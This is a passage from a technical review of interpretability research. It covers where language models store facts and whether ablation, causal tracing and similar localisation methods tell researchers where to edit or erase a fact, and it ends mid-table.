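Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, repeated the comparison in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model not trained for the purpose. The task was indirect object identification, using five pairs of prompts, each with different names. For each pair, Khemais used patching to search all 336 attention heads and 28 MLP layers and selected up to six components that together changed one answer into the other.

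Patching the selected components moved the score between 67% and 100% of the way to the donor's. Setting the same components to zero had a different effect in all five cases, with a gap of 0.22 to 0.85 of the full distance. The two interventions therefore had different effects in a real model too, but the theorem doesn't predict how large the gap should be. The comparison also involved several components that could affect one another, so it doesn't test the formulas for a single carrier.

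The sets of components that the search found bear more directly on location. One head appeared in all five sets and another in four. The other 16 components appeared in three sets at most, and most of them in only one. Khemais checked each set for superfluous members and found none, so someone studying a single pair would have had good reason to think all six components were essential to the task. Yet the task was the same each time. The model may use different components for different names. Or several components may be able to do the same work, and the search, which adds one component at a time, may have selected a different one in each case.

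## Evidence on where language models hold facts

Khemais's patching search selected different components for different pairs of names, but that task only required copying a name from the prompt. Earlier studies that used patching to look for stored facts pointed to a more definite place, the MLP layers in the middle of the model as they process the last token of the subject's name. Newer experiments support the view that processing at the subject's tokens is crucial. They also suggest that recalling one fact takes several layers, and that different ways of asking for the same fact depend on different parts of the model.

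### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct continuation is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researcher saves the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the subject. The prompt no longer identifies the Space Needle, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
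3. In the restored run, the researcher corrupts the subject again but copies one saved vector back in, at one token and one layer. All later layers then compute from the partly repaired stream.

The effect of a site is the probability it brings back:

effect = P(answer with the site restored) − P(answer in the corrupted run)

Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, using 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

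The vector at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added, so restoring it doesn't show which of them supplied the information. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. When they froze the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state, restoring the stream at a low layer no longer helped, but restoring it at a higher layer still did. Freezing the attention layers had no comparable effect. The early representation of the name is therefore useful only once the middle MLP layers have processed it.

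The pattern also appeared in two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) confirmed it in GPT-J, where the earliest attention layers also had a strong effect, probably because they join the tokens of a name. Individual prompts can differ from this pattern, as with "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was the first word of the name.

Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and adds facts it has memorised about that subject. These additions accumulate, and attention in higher layers copies the total to the last token. They conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

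Even on this localised view, recall is spread over a range of layers. Restoring the output of one MLP layer generally had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, and the 6.6 points come from restoring such a group. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which found that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit a fact, also restored several adjacent layers together. A peak at layer 17 in a causal trace therefore reflects the effect of restoring the layers around it as well.

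The weak effect of restoring single layers helps to distinguish whether layers hold copies of a fact, parts of it, or successive steps in retrieving it. If several layers held full copies, restoring the output of any one should bring back much of the answer. If they held successive steps, restoring the output of the last step should have the same effect, because that output already contains the result. If they held parts that add up, restoring one layer should recover little of the answer and restoring ten should recover much more, which is what Meng and colleagues found. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a logit can rise a long way from a low starting point while the probability barely moves. An average over 1,000 facts could also hide some facts that can be recovered by restoring a single layer.

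### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in single neurons. They used BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a blank in a sentence and can read the text on both sides of it. To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value w and accumulated the gradient of the right answer's probability P along the way:

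score = w · ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

The score as defined equals P(w) − P(0) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, which is the probability lost by zero-ablating that neuron alone. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. As with other single ablations, the score would tend to miss a fact held in two full copies.

For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that, across most wordings of the question, scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. They found about four "knowledge neurons" per fact, but this number is weak evidence of how BERT stores facts, because they adjusted the selection threshold until the average lay between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, compared with 0.09 for facts about different relations.

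Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered it by just 1.5%. The selected neurons clearly matter, but on average BERT kept about 71% of the original probability without them. Some of that probability may not depend on the fact at all. The rest must come from other neurons or attention heads, so the result is more consistent with several components each contributing part of the fact than with four neurons storing all of it.

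Most of these neurons were in BERT's top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues found that the middle layers mattered. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, where the model predicts the answer, and so could not have found a store that operates at the subject's tokens.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, objected that the same search finds equally specific locations for grammar. They applied it to the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" before a noun. One neuron in BERT was important for the singular words and another for the plural ones. Both were in the same upper layers as the knowledge neurons. Zeroing them changed the probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", a word that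 often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require one.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of which words tend to occur together, and that these patterns are not knowledge. When they repeated causal tracing on grammatical prompts, they could not distinguish separate middle and late sites. Many factual prompts also lacked this separation.

Finding neurons for grammar doesn't show that other neurons hold no facts. The small number of reversed choices also doesn't show that the neurons contributed little, because the model may have favored the correct form by a wide margin. The objection is stronger against the idea that a handful of neurons determines the answer, because the search is set up to return a handful for any target. Whether a word pattern counts as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined. A pattern linking "Wagner" to "baseball" would produce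 the correct answer to one prompt but might fail on another that asks for the same fact.

### Recall in stages

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a fact gets from the subject's tokens to the last token in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They prevented the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a run of neighbouring layers, nine at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% and had the largest effect at earlier layers. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", the last token therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

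Geva and colleagues then examined what the subject's last token contains by that stage. They applied the logit lens to that token after every layer and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel" and "Stark". After removing common words, they counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average embedding of the subject's tokens gave only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J.

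To find the source of this information, they zeroed the outputs of attention or MLP layers at that token, ten consecutive layers at a time. The early MLP layers were the main source. This is better evidence of storage than a lost answer because it concerns what the layers add. But the measure is limited, because words related to a subject may not include the answer to a particular question, and the logit lens can miss information.

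In the last stage, attention heads in the upper layers extract the answer from the enriched representation of the subject. Geva and colleagues observed this in about 70% of predictions. The weights of these heads often linked subjects to attributes. A head whose weights link Wagner to baseball, for example, stores some of the knowledge itself as well as passing information on. Overall, this account supports the view that MLP layers must enrich the subject before later heads can extract the answer. Within the enrichment stage, the contributions of several MLP layers may still add up.

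*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes another way contributions add up. Some heads at the last token attend mainly to the words that express the relation and hardly at all to the subject. In the Wagner prompt, such a head would attend to "plays the sport of" and raise the logits of baseball, tennis and other sports together. A head counts as a relation head if more than ten times as much of its direct contribution comes from the relation's tokens as from the subject's. Patching the top few relation heads didn't reduce performance on average, which indicates that they don't depend on the subject. Preliminary results suggest that this is less true in larger models.

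Relation heads would explain why wrong answers of the right kind, such as other sports when the answer is baseball, often score highly. They support the view that a model recalls a fact by adding up contributions from several components, but these contributions aren't pieces of one memory about Wagner. One component favours sports in general, so others must favour baseball in particular.

### Minimal paths through the layers

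Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers must process the subject before the model can give the answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they selected 2,000 CounterFact prompts whose answer is a single token that the model predicts correctly.

In one example, a model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". A "lock" operation copies the representation of "Angela Merkel" after one layer into the same tokens at every later layer, so that later layers can't develop it further. Locking too early makes the model produce a wrong or generic word. Here, layer 9 is the earliest at which locking still gives "German", so the subject needs no further processing after that layer.

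A second operation, "isolate", tests which of the layers up to that point are necessary. The researchers first run a matching prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English", and save the representation of his name at every layer. To test a path of layers 4 and 8, they feed Merkel's embedding directly into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 directly into layer 8. The other layers below 8 receive the representation of Gates, so anything they pass on to later tokens is about the wrong person. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the other layers to process Merkel's name.

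The search begins at the embedding and makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the example, jumping to layer 5 wrongly produces "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves the answer, and from there the search can jump to layer 8. It stops when locking the latest representation gives the right answer. Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal attribute-computation path.

Repeating the search without requiring the path to end by the layer found with the lock operation produced a different path that was also sufficient for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The table compares these alternatives with the primary paths. Path lengths count the embedding as a step, and layers are numbered from 0.

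| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Average final layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

A typical primary path therefore uses about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. In Qwen, 78.6% of primary paths skip at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better. The other two thirds or so of Llama's primary paths use every layer up to the point where they end.

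Within a path, the result supports the view that every step must run, because each layer works on the output of the one before it and the search can't skip more layers without losing the right answer. The evidence for each step is not quite as strong as "minimal" implies. The search never rechecks whether the finished path still needs an early layer. It also tests only whether the model answers correctly, so a path can count as sufficient even if it greatly reduces the right answer's lead over other answers.

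The alternative paths show that the model can reach the answer in more than one way. Hochman and colleagues note that their greedy search covers only a few of the possible combinations, so many more paths may exist. They joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one and obtained at least one new working path for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. Comparing these paths with random sets of the same number of layers would help show how selective they are.

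It is unclear whether the alternative paths contribute anything when nobody intervenes. They work when the experimenter replaces the subject's representation in all the layers that a path skips. In an ordinary run, the deeper layers receive a representation that the early layers have already enriched, and may do something else with it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the deeper paths could even be useless remnants of training.

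The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the intervention. When the researchers gave the skipped layers a copy of Merkel's latest representation instead of Gates's, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.73 on average, rather than 13.93. Their length changed much less, from 9.47 to 8.99. The length and depth of the primary paths barely changed.

### Does every layer on a path store something?

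According to Hochman and colleagues, a layer on a path might retrieve part of the fact from its weights, prepare the subject's representation for retrieval, or convert a retrieved fact into a form that later layers can use. Only the first would mean that the layer stores part of the fact. Yet they conclude from the paths that models store knowledge across the weights of several layers. Their conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because losing any of the three functions would have the same effect on the answer.

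The fact might not be stored in the layers on the path. The interventions change only the subject's tokens, and every layer still runs at the tokens after the subject. Geva and colleagues' results suggest that an attention head at the last token could have a link from Merkel to German in its weights. If so, the path might only need to turn the name into a form that the head can use.

Hochman and colleagues supplied only the final representation from each path to the layers above it, while everything below carried information about the wrong person. The model still answered correctly in 55.5% of cases for Llama's primary paths and 43.95% for Qwen's. In the other cases, it also needed earlier representations from the path. About half of Llama's primary paths and 64% of Qwen's contained at least one layer that had to pass correct information about the subject to later tokens. In around 15% of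 all paths, this was necessary even at layer 0, where Hochman and colleagues had not expected the model to have computed the attribute yet. Information about the name itself may therefore reach later tokens and help to retrieve the answer there.

Other evidence makes it less likely that the paths only assemble a name. The researchers inserted the representation from each step of a path into another prompt and tested whether the model could write out the subject's full name. Only 12.9% of Llama's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's had a step where it could. But the model might recognise a person without having the name in a form this test can detect.

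The alternative paths are evidence that the model has substitute computations, but not that it has two copies of a fact. Hochman and colleagues count a path as different even if it shares some layers with the primary one, and a shared layer could contain the only copy. Even two paths with no layers in common could feed into the same attention head, and the fact could be stored there.

### Different ways of asking for the same fact

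Hochman and colleagues tested sentences that stop just before the answer. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked for the same fact in several formats. For the capital of France, these included an open question, a sentence with a missing word, a multiple-choice question and a true-or-false statement. A conventional database would answer all of these from the same record.

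The first test followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. If all formats use one store, a fact that the model can retrieve in one format should also be available in any other format it has learned to handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable combinations of fact and format, the fact wasn't available by the expected point. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%. This is evidence against a single store that works equally well for every question, although a model could also fail because it hasn't yet learned to connect a new format to a stored fact.

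They then searched for the parts of a model that support one fact in one format. For each pairing of fact and format, they trained a mask, a list of attention heads and neurons to switch off. The training rewarded masks that damaged the chosen answer without harming other facts in the same format or the same fact in other formats. It also favoured small masks whose components' activations could restore the answer after the researchers replaced the subject's name with meaningless letters. The masks for different formats of one fact could not share any components. Elhelo and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using wordings they had left out of the training.

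In OLMo-2-7B, on facts about countries' official languages, zero-ablating the selected components lowered accuracy on the chosen fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Other models and relations showed a similar pattern. Even when masks could overlap, the neurons selected for two formats of the same fact had only about 5% in common. Random sets from the same layers had 0.4% in common, so the formats may share a small core of neurons.

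The separation was cleaner for some formats than for others. Elhelo and colleagues gave each mask a score that is zero if it removes the chosen answer completely and harms nothing else. Scores averaged 0.21 for formats that require the model to choose or judge an answer and 0.11 for those that require it to produce one. Judging statements true or false had the highest average, at 0.25. A high score can mean that the damage spread to other questions or that the mask failed to remove the chosen answer, so these averages don't measure the spread alone.

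Switching off the components for one question format removed much of the model's accuracy on that format, even though the components for the other formats remained intact. If the components for open and multiple-choice questions held interchangeable copies of the same facts, switching off one set should have done little harm. Elhelo and colleagues also distinguish their finding from simple redundancy, and it is closer to what Tononi and colleagues call degeneracy.

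Other components partly replaced the ablated ones when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. When Gemma-2-9B was asked which country a landmark is in, switching off the components for a question format lowered direct accuracy by 20% to 72%, but accuracy with reasoning by only 12% to 30%. Switching off the components for another format, the most damaging one for each fact, lowered direct accuracy by at most 8% and accuracy with reasoning by 11% to 31%. Written reasoning apparently lets the model use components it normally uses for other kinds of question. Whether a fact survives an ablation can therefore depend on whether the model has to answer immediately.

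The model could still have a shared store. The training penalised any mask that damaged the same fact in other formats, so it would steer the search away from components that all formats use. Elhelo and colleagues reply that removing a shared store should damage every format, and that removing a general mechanism for reading from it should damage every fact. Neither happened, so the masks didn't remove such a store or mechanism, but either could exist among the components they left alone. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may contribute to a fact and that they haven't counted how many sets of components encode it.

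The test of whether a mask can restore an answer has a similar limit. The test copies the selected components' activations from a run on the original prompt, and those activations may already include information that earlier components retrieved.

The simplest version of the idea, that each fact has one location, is still hard to defend. A search that uses only incomplete sentences may find the components needed for completing sentences but miss those needed for judging a statement. This also limits what we can conclude from the Hydra study and from Hochman and colleagues' paths, because both relied on CounterFact prompts that the model had to complete.

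### Facts learned in fine-tuning

The clearest evidence that models store copies of a fact in several layers concerns facts learned in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts. Elhelo and colleagues report that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt showed in 2025 that models store such facts redundantly across layers, and that these copies support different kinds of multi-step reasoning.

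Copies of a fact at different depths could be useful because layers run in order. Suppose a model has learned that a fictional athlete plays for the Pirates, and is asked which city the athlete's team is in. The model has to retrieve the team early enough for later layers to use it to find the city. A copy of the first fact in one of the last layers could replace an earlier copy on a direct question about the team, but it would come too late for this one.

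Models may store facts from their original training differently from facts added by fine-tuning. The original training usually presents a fact in many contexts over a long period, whereas fine-tuning can add one from a few similar sentences. Elhelo and colleagues found that storage is also specific to the kind of question for facts from the original training, but they didn't test whether several layers hold interchangeable copies of those facts. They suggest repeating the search for the same fact and format after excluding the components already found. If a second set of components were both necessary and sufficient, the model would have more than one set supporting the fact.

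## Whether a location found by ablation tells us where to edit or erase a fact

Editing and erasing a fact are unreliable checks on where a model stores it. If layer 12 stores the fact that Honus Wagner played baseball, changing that layer's weights should change the fact and little else. But researchers can often rewrite a fact by changing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. They can also stop a model from giving an answer without removing the knowledge behind it.

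### Comparing edits with locations, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit with their method, ROME, by using causal tracing, which hides the subject's name with noise and then restores saved activations. ROME first searches for an output vector that makes the model give a new answer. It then changes the output matrix of one MLP layer so that the layer produces this vector when it processes the subject's name. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default, based on the average tracing results.

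In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing with editing for individual facts. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to replace each with a false one, at nine different layers in turn. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability P of the false answer:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

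They also measured, for each layer, how much of the true answer's lost probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers. For many facts this tracing effect peaked well away from layer 6, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, editing layer 6 should have worked less well for these facts. Instead, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

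The 94.7% of variation explained by the choice of layer is less informative than it looks. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer. ROME changes what a layer does at the subject's tokens, and no attention layer follows the last MLP layer to carry that change to the end of the prompt. Nearly all the other edits succeeded, which left little variation for tracing results to explain. But this can't fully account for how little tracing added. On paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to just 30.3%.

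Hase and colleagues also replaced tracing with an ablation. They zeroed the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens in five layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability was lost. The correlation between this loss and edit success was again close to zero at each layer, which is the most direct evidence that an ablation result doesn't identify the layer to edit. The conclusion also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of factual questions, with tracing windows of ten layers, and even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

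Replacing a fact might be the wrong task for this comparison, so they also tried four other tasks, using ROME and three other editing methods. The table illustrates the tasks with their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the largest increase in explained variation from adding the tracing results, across the four methods.

| Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added (percentage points) |
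|---|---|
| Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Give the answer that the model gives when noise hides the name | 1.5 |
| Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Answer "Spain" even when noise hides the name | 3.2 |

The last task is most like causal tracing, because both start from a noisy name and try to restore the right answer. Even for this task, the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing effect did.

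Tracing was more useful for coarser choices, such as which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when it edits the model's response to that token than to others. The best layer also depends on which side effects matter. Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit disturbed the model's other descriptions of the subject. On this measure, later layers were generally better to edit, which is roughly the reverse of the pattern for their other measures.

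### Why an edit can work where the fact is not stored

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "baseball" leads "tennis" by 4 logits and that the whole lead comes from a fact stored in layer 12. A researcher edits layer 5 so that Wagner's name adds 6 to the logit of "tennis". The model now outputs "tennis", which leads by 2, although layer 12's weights are unchanged and it still contributes 4 logits in favor of "baseball".

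Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME works by overriding what other layers contribute. They found this puzzling, because later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones. ROME may avoid the problem by searching for a new vector separately for each layer it edits, so that the following layers can use it. If overriding is the explanation, a successful edit at layer 5 doesn't show that layer 5 stored the fact, and it isn't evidence against a trace that peaks at layer 12.

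Hochman and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on their finding that several layers must process a subject before the model can recall a fact about it. An edit could succeed by changing any of these steps, even one that doesn't retrieve the fact. They didn't test this by editing a model. Their explanation suggests that edits should work best at layers on a fact's path, which is hard to reconcile with ROME's success as late as layer 25 of GPT-J. The primary paths they found in Llama 3.1 8B ended much earlier on average. The models differ, and the alternative paths go deeper, but overriding explains the late successes more simply.

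On either explanation, tracing shows where a run carries information about the fact, while editing success shows where a change can alter the answer.

### Results from newer models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison in LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of always writing from left to right. In both, causal tracing, ablation of MLP layers and a gradient-based score closely agreed on the location. But when the researchers edited four layers at a time throughout each model, the best layers to edit matched that location only in LLaDA. The correlation across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than the scores suggested.

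The result for LLaDA concerns the general pattern across layers, not individual facts, so it doesn't contradict the earlier study. The layers with the largest tracing effects can be the best to edit in general, even if tracing one fact doesn't help a researcher choose a layer for that fact.

The layer where tracing locates a fact can also change with the wording of the prompt. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing knowledge, tracing placed the answer "Paris" at layer 16 for a prompt saying that the Eiffel Tower "is in the middle of" somewhere, at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a prompt calling the tower "the most iconic structure in" a place. Three prompts about one landmark are weak evidence, but they fit Elhelo and colleagues' finding that a model relies on different components for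 different formats of the same question.

Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026) used it to select layers 2 to 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the effect peaked at layer 4. Showing that tracing is a good way to choose layers requires comparing them with layers chosen another way. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) did this in Gemma3, a model that handles images as well as text. Edits to layers chosen by tracing scored 95.2 for success, and edits to the last three layers scored 94.8. The layers chosen by tracing did better on a finer-grained test of whether the edit generalised, at 75.0 against 70.9, but the last three layers did better on the corresponding test of whether it left other knowledge alone, at 19.8 against 17.4. In this model, the choice of layers hardly affected whether an edit worked, but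 it did affect how far the edit spread.

### Why a missing answer is not an erased fact

Unlearning methods try to remove particular information, such as someone's personal data, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers usually judge these methods by the model's answers, but a model can stop giving an answer while it still stores the fact. Unlearning judged this way may therefore be no stricter a test of where a fact is stored than replacing the fact, which can work by adding a stronger signal without removing the old one.

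Suppose again that only layer 12 stores Wagner's sport, but that layer 18 uses it to complete sentences and layer 20 uses it to classify statements as true or false. If unlearning changes only layer 18, the model can no longer correctly complete "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", but it still classifies "Wagner played baseball" as true. A little further training might also restore the connection through layer 18.

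Rephrased questions and brief retraining can reveal a fact that unlearning has only hidden. If the retraining text mentions Wagner's sport, the model may just learn the fact again. But if the text covers only other athletes and the model goes back to answering "baseball", it probably still had some of the information about Wagner.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments to test whether finding and changing particular parameters is an effective way to remove knowledge, and concluded that it isn't. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, describes a similar result, in which changing randomly selected regions of a model worked just as well as changing regions chosen by localization. If random regions work, then a model losing an answer after one region is changed is weak evidence that the region stored the fact.

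These results measure how well unlearning works but don't show whether the methods reached the right parameters. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, examined the parameters directly and found vectors in the weights of two language models that appeared to encode particular concepts, judging by the words each vector promotes. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use when the model ran. Ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to prompts designed to extract it. So a location can be useful for erasing a fact when researchers identify it from what the weights contain, rather than only from how much an intervention changes the answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) likewise argues for using an understanding of the mechanism to choose where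 to edit, so that unlearning is more robust.

### Erasing facts from known locations

Nobody knows the true location of a fact in an ordinary model, so grading one localisation method against another measures only how well the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by deciding in advance where their models could store certain facts.

Researchers continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of invented people. They divided 1,200 of these people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. The eligible weights excluded the last two layers, which the researchers later trained to answer questions. They then tried to erase what the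 models had learned about three of the groups and keep the rest.

They compared three existing unlearning methods with their own method, OracleGrad, which is given the right weights and can change only those. To measure precision, they calculated the chance that a random weight from the right set would have a higher change score than a random weight from outside it. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model.

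| Method | How it chooses weights | Forgetting, judged by answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Early-to-middle MLP layers, based on earlier tracing work | Weakest | Below 0.515 |
| MemFlex | Parts where gradients for the facts to erase and to keep diverge | Second weakest | Below 0.515 |
| SimNPO | No localisation | Close to OracleGrad | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | Receives the true location | Strongest | 0.915 |

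SimNPO made the model forget almost as well as OracleGrad did, although its changes were barely concentrated in the right weights. A test of the model's answers alone would therefore seem to show that SimNPO had located the facts. AlphaEdit and MemFlex were imprecise even within the parts of the model they were allowed to change.

Boglioni and colleagues then briefly retrained the models on questions about other invented people, whose details the models had also memorised. They questioned each model up to 200 times about each of 100 erased people and counted the people for whom a detail leaked at least once. Many of the email addresses erased by AlphaEdit and MemFlex came back, as did some of those erased by SimNPO. Those erased by OracleGrad leaked least. Since the retraining text didn't contain the erased details, the leaks are good evidence that the models had kept them.

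The case for precise erasure is weaker than the case against judging erasure by the model's answers. OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in both their training objectives and the weights they change, so location may not account for the whole difference in results. Running OracleGrad's objective on an equally large random set of weights would separate the effect of location from that of the objective. OracleGrad was also no more resistant to retraining than SimNPO for driving licence and phone numbers. SimNPO resisted retraining better than the two localised methods, despite having almost no precision.

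These models also store facts in an artificial way. An ordinary model has no rule confining a person's details to a random 5% of its weights, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that such models may not store memories so locally. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about where a fact is stored as only one input when choosing which parameters an unlearning method should update.

### Moving an activation into another prompt

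Editing and erasing change the weights. We can also test a claim about a component without changing them, by copying its activation into a different prompt and checking whether its supposed function transfers. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, did this for attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as arithmetic, comparing numbers, and adding or subtracting clock times.

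Ablating five selected heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on the clock tasks and by at most 0.486 on any other type of task. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's normal activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the ablation damage. Many researchers would take this as good evidence that the leading head selects the operation.

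Quirke then copied the head's activation from a prompt that asks for addition into a matched prompt that asks for subtraction. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the corresponding rise was 1.338. The activation therefore carried something general about the source prompt, with no sign that it carried "add" in particular. None of the other heads or groups of heads for which Quirke showed successful repair transferred a specific operation either.

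A head may have the function even if the transfer fails. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the method misses some kinds of transferable information. In one check, a vector known to carry a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite.

These tasks involve computation, and Quirke used factual recall only as a control, but the same test could be useful for facts. A researcher could copy a layer's output from the Wagner prompt into a prompt about a tennis player and check whether this raises "baseball" more than copying the output from another tennis player's prompt does. If it does, the output carries something that leads to Wagner's sport, although a layer that only relays this information could also pass the test.

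### Whether an ablation harms only its own task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested whether circuits, the small sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a task, are specific to that task. They used six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science exam questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they ablated its own circuit and then the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is

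gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

They built circuits both from whole components (heads and MLP layers) and from single neurons. Each cell below gives the results for two methods of finding circuits.

| Parts of the circuit | Specificity gap (percentage points) | Median share of one example's circuit that recurs across the task |
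|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 0.7 and 5.4 | 88.6% and 78.4% |
| Single neurons | 29.4 and 26.8 | 3.9% and 4.5% |

For most tasks, removing a circuit of heads and MLP layers did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type, so these circuits matter. But removing another task's circuit usually did about as much damage as removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, including 14 MLP layers. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Among the circuits of heads and MLP layers, addition's was an exception, because removing the components unique to it reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

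The circuits also depended more on the method than on the task. Two circuits found for the same task by different methods had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits found for two different tasks by one of those methods had an overlap of 0.56.

A comparison with a random control set is not enough to show that a layer stores a fact, because a layer that many tasks need would pass the same test. Li and Subramani warn that editing a weight matrix shared by many tasks may affect other behaviour. The size of this effect depends on the edit, since ROME makes a much narrower change to an MLP layer than ablating the whole layer would.

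### The evidence a storage claim needs

The table shows the evidence that would support a claim that layer 12 stores Wagner's sport.

| Evidence | How to obtain it | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Graded or repeated intervention | Move the layer's output in steps towards its value for a tennis player, and repeat the ablation with several replacement values | Damage caused by one unnatural replacement value |
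| Joint ablation | Remove the layer together with suspected substitutes | Other layers that can also supply the answer |
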